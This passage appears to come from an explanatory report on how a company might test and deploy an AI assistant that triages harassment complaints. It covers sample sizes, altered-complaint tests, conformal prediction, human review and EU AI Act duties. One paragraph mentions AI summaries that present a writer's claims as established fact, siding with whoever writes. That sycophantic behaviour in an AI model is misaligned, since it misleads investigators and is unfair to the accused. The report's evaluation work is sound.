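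The company should report results for the 120 disputed complaints separately. Models often give a single answer where people are divided, as Russo and colleagues found with everyday dilemmas, so a confident answer to a disputed complaint means little. The company can treat these complaints as urgent, since reading a complaint early does little harm. Unanimous labels can also be wrong if the investigators share a blind spot, which is a reason to include people from different offices and backgrounds.

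### How many cases are enough?

An AI that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some later. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n cases without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the AI makes no mistakes in 300 cases, the company could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If it makes one or two, the company needs more cases to support the same claim.

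| Mistakes in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The company can measure how often the AI misses urgent complaints only by testing it on urgent complaints. A year's records contain 60 of them, so even if the AI caught them all, the company could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 5%. The company would need five years of records to show that the rate is below 1%. It could add invented complaints, but these may be more typical than the ones employees write.

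The figures for smaller groups are even less certain. If 12 of the urgent complaints came from people writing in a second language and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate for such complaints could still be as high as 22%.

### Changing the complaints

Next, the company can make altered copies of the complaints. Some changes, such as a calmer tone or a different order of events, should not affect the AI's answer. Others, such as adding that the accused has a key to the writer's flat, should affect it. The test needs both kinds, because an AI that called every complaint urgent would pass a test that used only the first kind.

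Suppose the company rewrites 200 complaints in a calmer tone, and the AI changes 14 ratings from urgent to ordinary and two from ordinary to urgent. If tone had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. Running the original complaints twice would show how often the AI changes its answer when the text stays the same.

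To test whether the AI notices missing information, the company can delete the sentence saying that the accused is the writer's manager. A good assistant should then ask about their relationship or pass the complaint to a person. The company can also give the AI the accused person's account of the same incident. The AI might reasonably rate that account as less urgent, since the two accounts differ. But if its summary of each account presents the writer's claims as established facts, it is siding with whoever is writing, much as models do when people ask whether they were in the wrong.

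The results should include the AI's performance on the groups where it does worst, as well as the average. If the AI misses 3 of the 60 urgent complaints, its overall miss rate is 5%. But if all three are among the 12 from second-language writers, the miss rate for that group is 25%.

However, at least one group will often look bad by chance. Suppose an AI has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten groups, and the test has 20 cases per group. There is about a 36% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 25% or more. The company should check a bad result on new cases and have people read that group's complaints in the meantime.

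### Drafting, advising or deciding

The AI could draft summaries and replies, advise investigators on priority, or decide the order of the queue. Even drafting, which sounds safest, can determine the outcome if investigators read only the summary and it leaves out the sentence about the car. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) similarly treats an AI system as making an employment decision even when a person formally makes it but relies significantly on the system's output.

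A cautious deployer could let the AI move complaints up the queue but never down. If the AI missed an urgent complaint, investigators would still read it within about a week, as they do now. If the AI moved 90 complaints a year to the front, that would be fewer than two a week, so the other complaints would hardly wait longer.

Replies need more caution, because an investigator can't undo the effect of a message telling a frightened employee that she is overreacting. The company could let the AI draft replies but have a person read each one alongside the original complaint.

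### Choosing which cases to pass on

The company also needs a rule for escalating complaints to a person for same-day review when the AI's answer is doubtful. Four methods can help identify these cases.

**Stated confidence.** The company asks the AI for a probability with each answer and escalates anything below, say, 90%. This works well only if the confidence is *calibrated*, so that answers given at 90% are right 90% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because an AI that states 90% for every answer and is right 90% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the company choose which answers to check.

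A model that is well calibrated on one social task may be poorly calibrated on another. For example, the model Jev's most confident answers were nearly always right on one theory of mind benchmark but wrong about a third of the time on another. The company should therefore compare confidence with accuracy on its own complaints, separately for urgent and ordinary ones.

The company runs each complaint through the AI ten times and escalates it if the answers differ. This detects unstable answers but not consistent mistakes. In one of Mittelstädt and colleagues' workplace situations, all five chatbots missed the best action every time. Rewording the complaint between runs is a stricter check because it also detects answers that depend on phrasing.

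**Conformal prediction** uses past cases to decide when the AI should give more than one possible answer. The company takes n complaints with known labels and gives each a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the AI gave to the correct label. A high score means the AI gave the correct label a low probability. The company ranks the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as its limit, where α is the error rate it will accept.

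With 99 complaints and α = 10%, the limit is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, then for a new complaint the company keeps every label whose score (1 minus the label's probability) is at most 0.7.

| Probability of "urgent" | Probability of "ordinary" | Labels kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Ordinary | The complaint stays in the queue |
| 35% | 65% | Urgent and ordinary | A person looks at it the same day |

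If new complaints are like the old ones, the labels kept will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. But when the company keeps only one label, that label can be wrong more than 10% of the time. All the errors occur in these cases, because one of the labels has to be correct when the company keeps both. If it keeps both for a fifth of complaints and the overall error rate is 10%, the error rate among the rest is 12.5%.

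The average can also hide a poor result for urgent complaints. If the method keeps the correct label for 95% of ordinary complaints and only 45% of urgent ones, the overall figure is still 90%, because nine complaints in ten are ordinary. Setting a separate limit for each label fixes this, but requires enough examples of urgent complaints. The guarantee also no longer holds if the complaints change, for example after a scandal in one department.

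The company could train a separate classifier to predict when the AI will be wrong, using features such as a complaint's topic, language and length. But a good AI makes few mistakes for the classifier to learn from. If the AI got 24 of last year's complaints wrong, the classifier might learn that short complaints are risky, when the real problem is understatement. Fixed rules are simpler. The company could escalate every complaint that mentions violence, stalking or suicide, whatever the AI's answer, but this rule would miss the complaint about the supervisor waiting by the car.

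To compare the methods fairly, the company can have each one escalate the same number of complaints. If each escalates 120 of the 600, random selection would catch about 5 of the 24 mistakes, so a method that catches 15 is clearly useful. The company should count missed urgent complaints separately and try combinations of methods. After launch, investigators should check a random sample of the complaints that were not escalated to learn which mistakes all the methods miss.

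### Does human review help?

Escalating a case to a person is useful only if that person improves the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

The marketing site Martech Zone gives the average effect as −0.23, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, but wrongly says that the combination of people and AI does worse than "either working alone". A combination can do worse than AI alone and still do better than people alone, so it could be an improvement if the company's alternative is investigators working without the AI.

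According to MIT Sloan, combining people and AI was more promising for creating content and for tasks where people were better than AI to begin with. In *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024), the designer Josh Clark describes a contrasting case, in which AI alone was 73% accurate at detecting fake reviews and giving people the final decision made the results worse. Presumably, people who are worse at a task are also worse at recognising when the AI is wrong.

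By this pattern, the investigators would gain more from AI drafts than from AI advice on priority. But the experiments predate today's models and covered many kinds of task, so the company has reason to test its own reviewers instead of assuming they will show the same pattern. Better models could make human review less useful by outperforming people at more tasks, or more useful if the models' remaining mistakes are easy for people to spot.

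Later work on medical diagnosis was more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes.

Whether this would work for harassment complaints depends on how much the mistakes overlap. Suppose the AI and an investigator each miss 10% of urgent complaints, and the company treats a complaint as urgent if either of them flags it. Together they miss only 1% of urgent complaints if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 10% if they both overlook the same understated complaints.

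The company could also give more weight to the more confident judgment. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) explore this approach in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. In a simple version, the company multiplies the odds. If the AI gives 4 to 1 in favour of "urgent" and the investigator gives 3 to 2 against, the combined odds are 8 to 3 in favour, or about 73%. This calculation assumes that both answers were equally likely beforehand, that both judges are well calibrated and that their mistakes are unrelated.

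An investigator who has already seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistake, so recording a separate judgment first is safer. The company can measure this effect by randomly assigning test complaints to the AI alone, an investigator alone, an investigator who sees the AI's answer first, and an investigator who sees it only after recording a judgment. It can also include some AI answers it knows are wrong and count how many the investigators correct.

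After launch, the company should record and analyse every case in which an investigator overrules the AI, as the law firm DLA Piper recommends. If the AI is wrong about 10% of complaints and investigators change only 2% of its answers, at least 8% of the final decisions are still wrong. The economist Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

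### Retesting and telling users what to expect

The company needs to repeat the test when the provider updates the model, and it should compare the two versions complaint by complaint. If the old version got 24 of 600 complaints wrong and the new one gets 18 wrong, the new version may have corrected 16 mistakes and added 10. Chance could easily explain the drop from 24 to 18. If most of the new mistakes are missed urgent complaints, the update has made the assistant worse for this purpose.

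The company should also retest the AI after changing its instructions, tools or settings, since changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games. It would then have to recalculate its confidence thresholds and conformal limits. It should keep the test complaints out of the provider's training data and add recent complaints to the test each year.

Investigators also need to know where the assistant is weak. Morris and colleagues propose showing users a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses, perhaps in the document that describes the system. They also suggest tutorials that demonstrate both, and having the model warn users about its limits or recommend a more suitable model. They think users may find profiles of practical skills, such as writing, easier to interpret than profiles of cognitive abilities, such as memory.

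Even "social-emotional skills" is too broad a category for an investigator. A local profile would be more useful. It might show, for example, that the assistant missed none of 48 urgent complaints from native speakers but 3 of 12 from second-language writers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may confuse people, and earlier research found that teaching people about a model's errors did not make the answers they reached with the model more accurate. The company should therefore test whether the profile changes what investigators do.

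Morris and colleagues also recommend comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users perceive. The company could ask investigators to predict which complaints the assistant will get wrong. If they expect mistakes on angry complaints but the assistant mostly makes them on calm ones, they are probably checking the wrong cases.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, such behaviour can include following workplace rules and interacting with colleagues. An assistant that assessed the people named in complaints could therefore be high-risk.

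The classification is less certain for an assistant that only decides which complaint to read first. Its provider might argue that this is a narrow preparatory task, which the Act can exempt unless the system profiles people. Having an investigator approve every answer would not be enough to change the classification.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers must do:

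- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using it at work
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them

Neither article explicitly requires a deployer to measure whether review reduces mistakes. The company could appoint well-trained overseers and still find that their review makes decisions worse.

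These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as employment. For most systems already on the market by then, the rules will apply only if the design later changes significantly, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

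The 2026 amendments also allow deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Deployers must meet strict conditions, including that other data would not be enough. This could help the company find groups whose complaints the assistant handles badly. Deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

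The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. The ban therefore doesn't stop the complaint assistant from inferring fear from what an employee writes. But if the company opened a telephone line and had the AI infer fear from employees' voices, it would probably break the law. The exception for medical and safety purposes is narrow and does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout.

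The ban stops a call centre from using AI to track its employees' emotions, but not from using AI to detect anger in a customer's voice and transfer the call to a person. The draft guidelines classify the customer system as high-risk, so a call centre that adds one would also take on the stricter duties once they apply.
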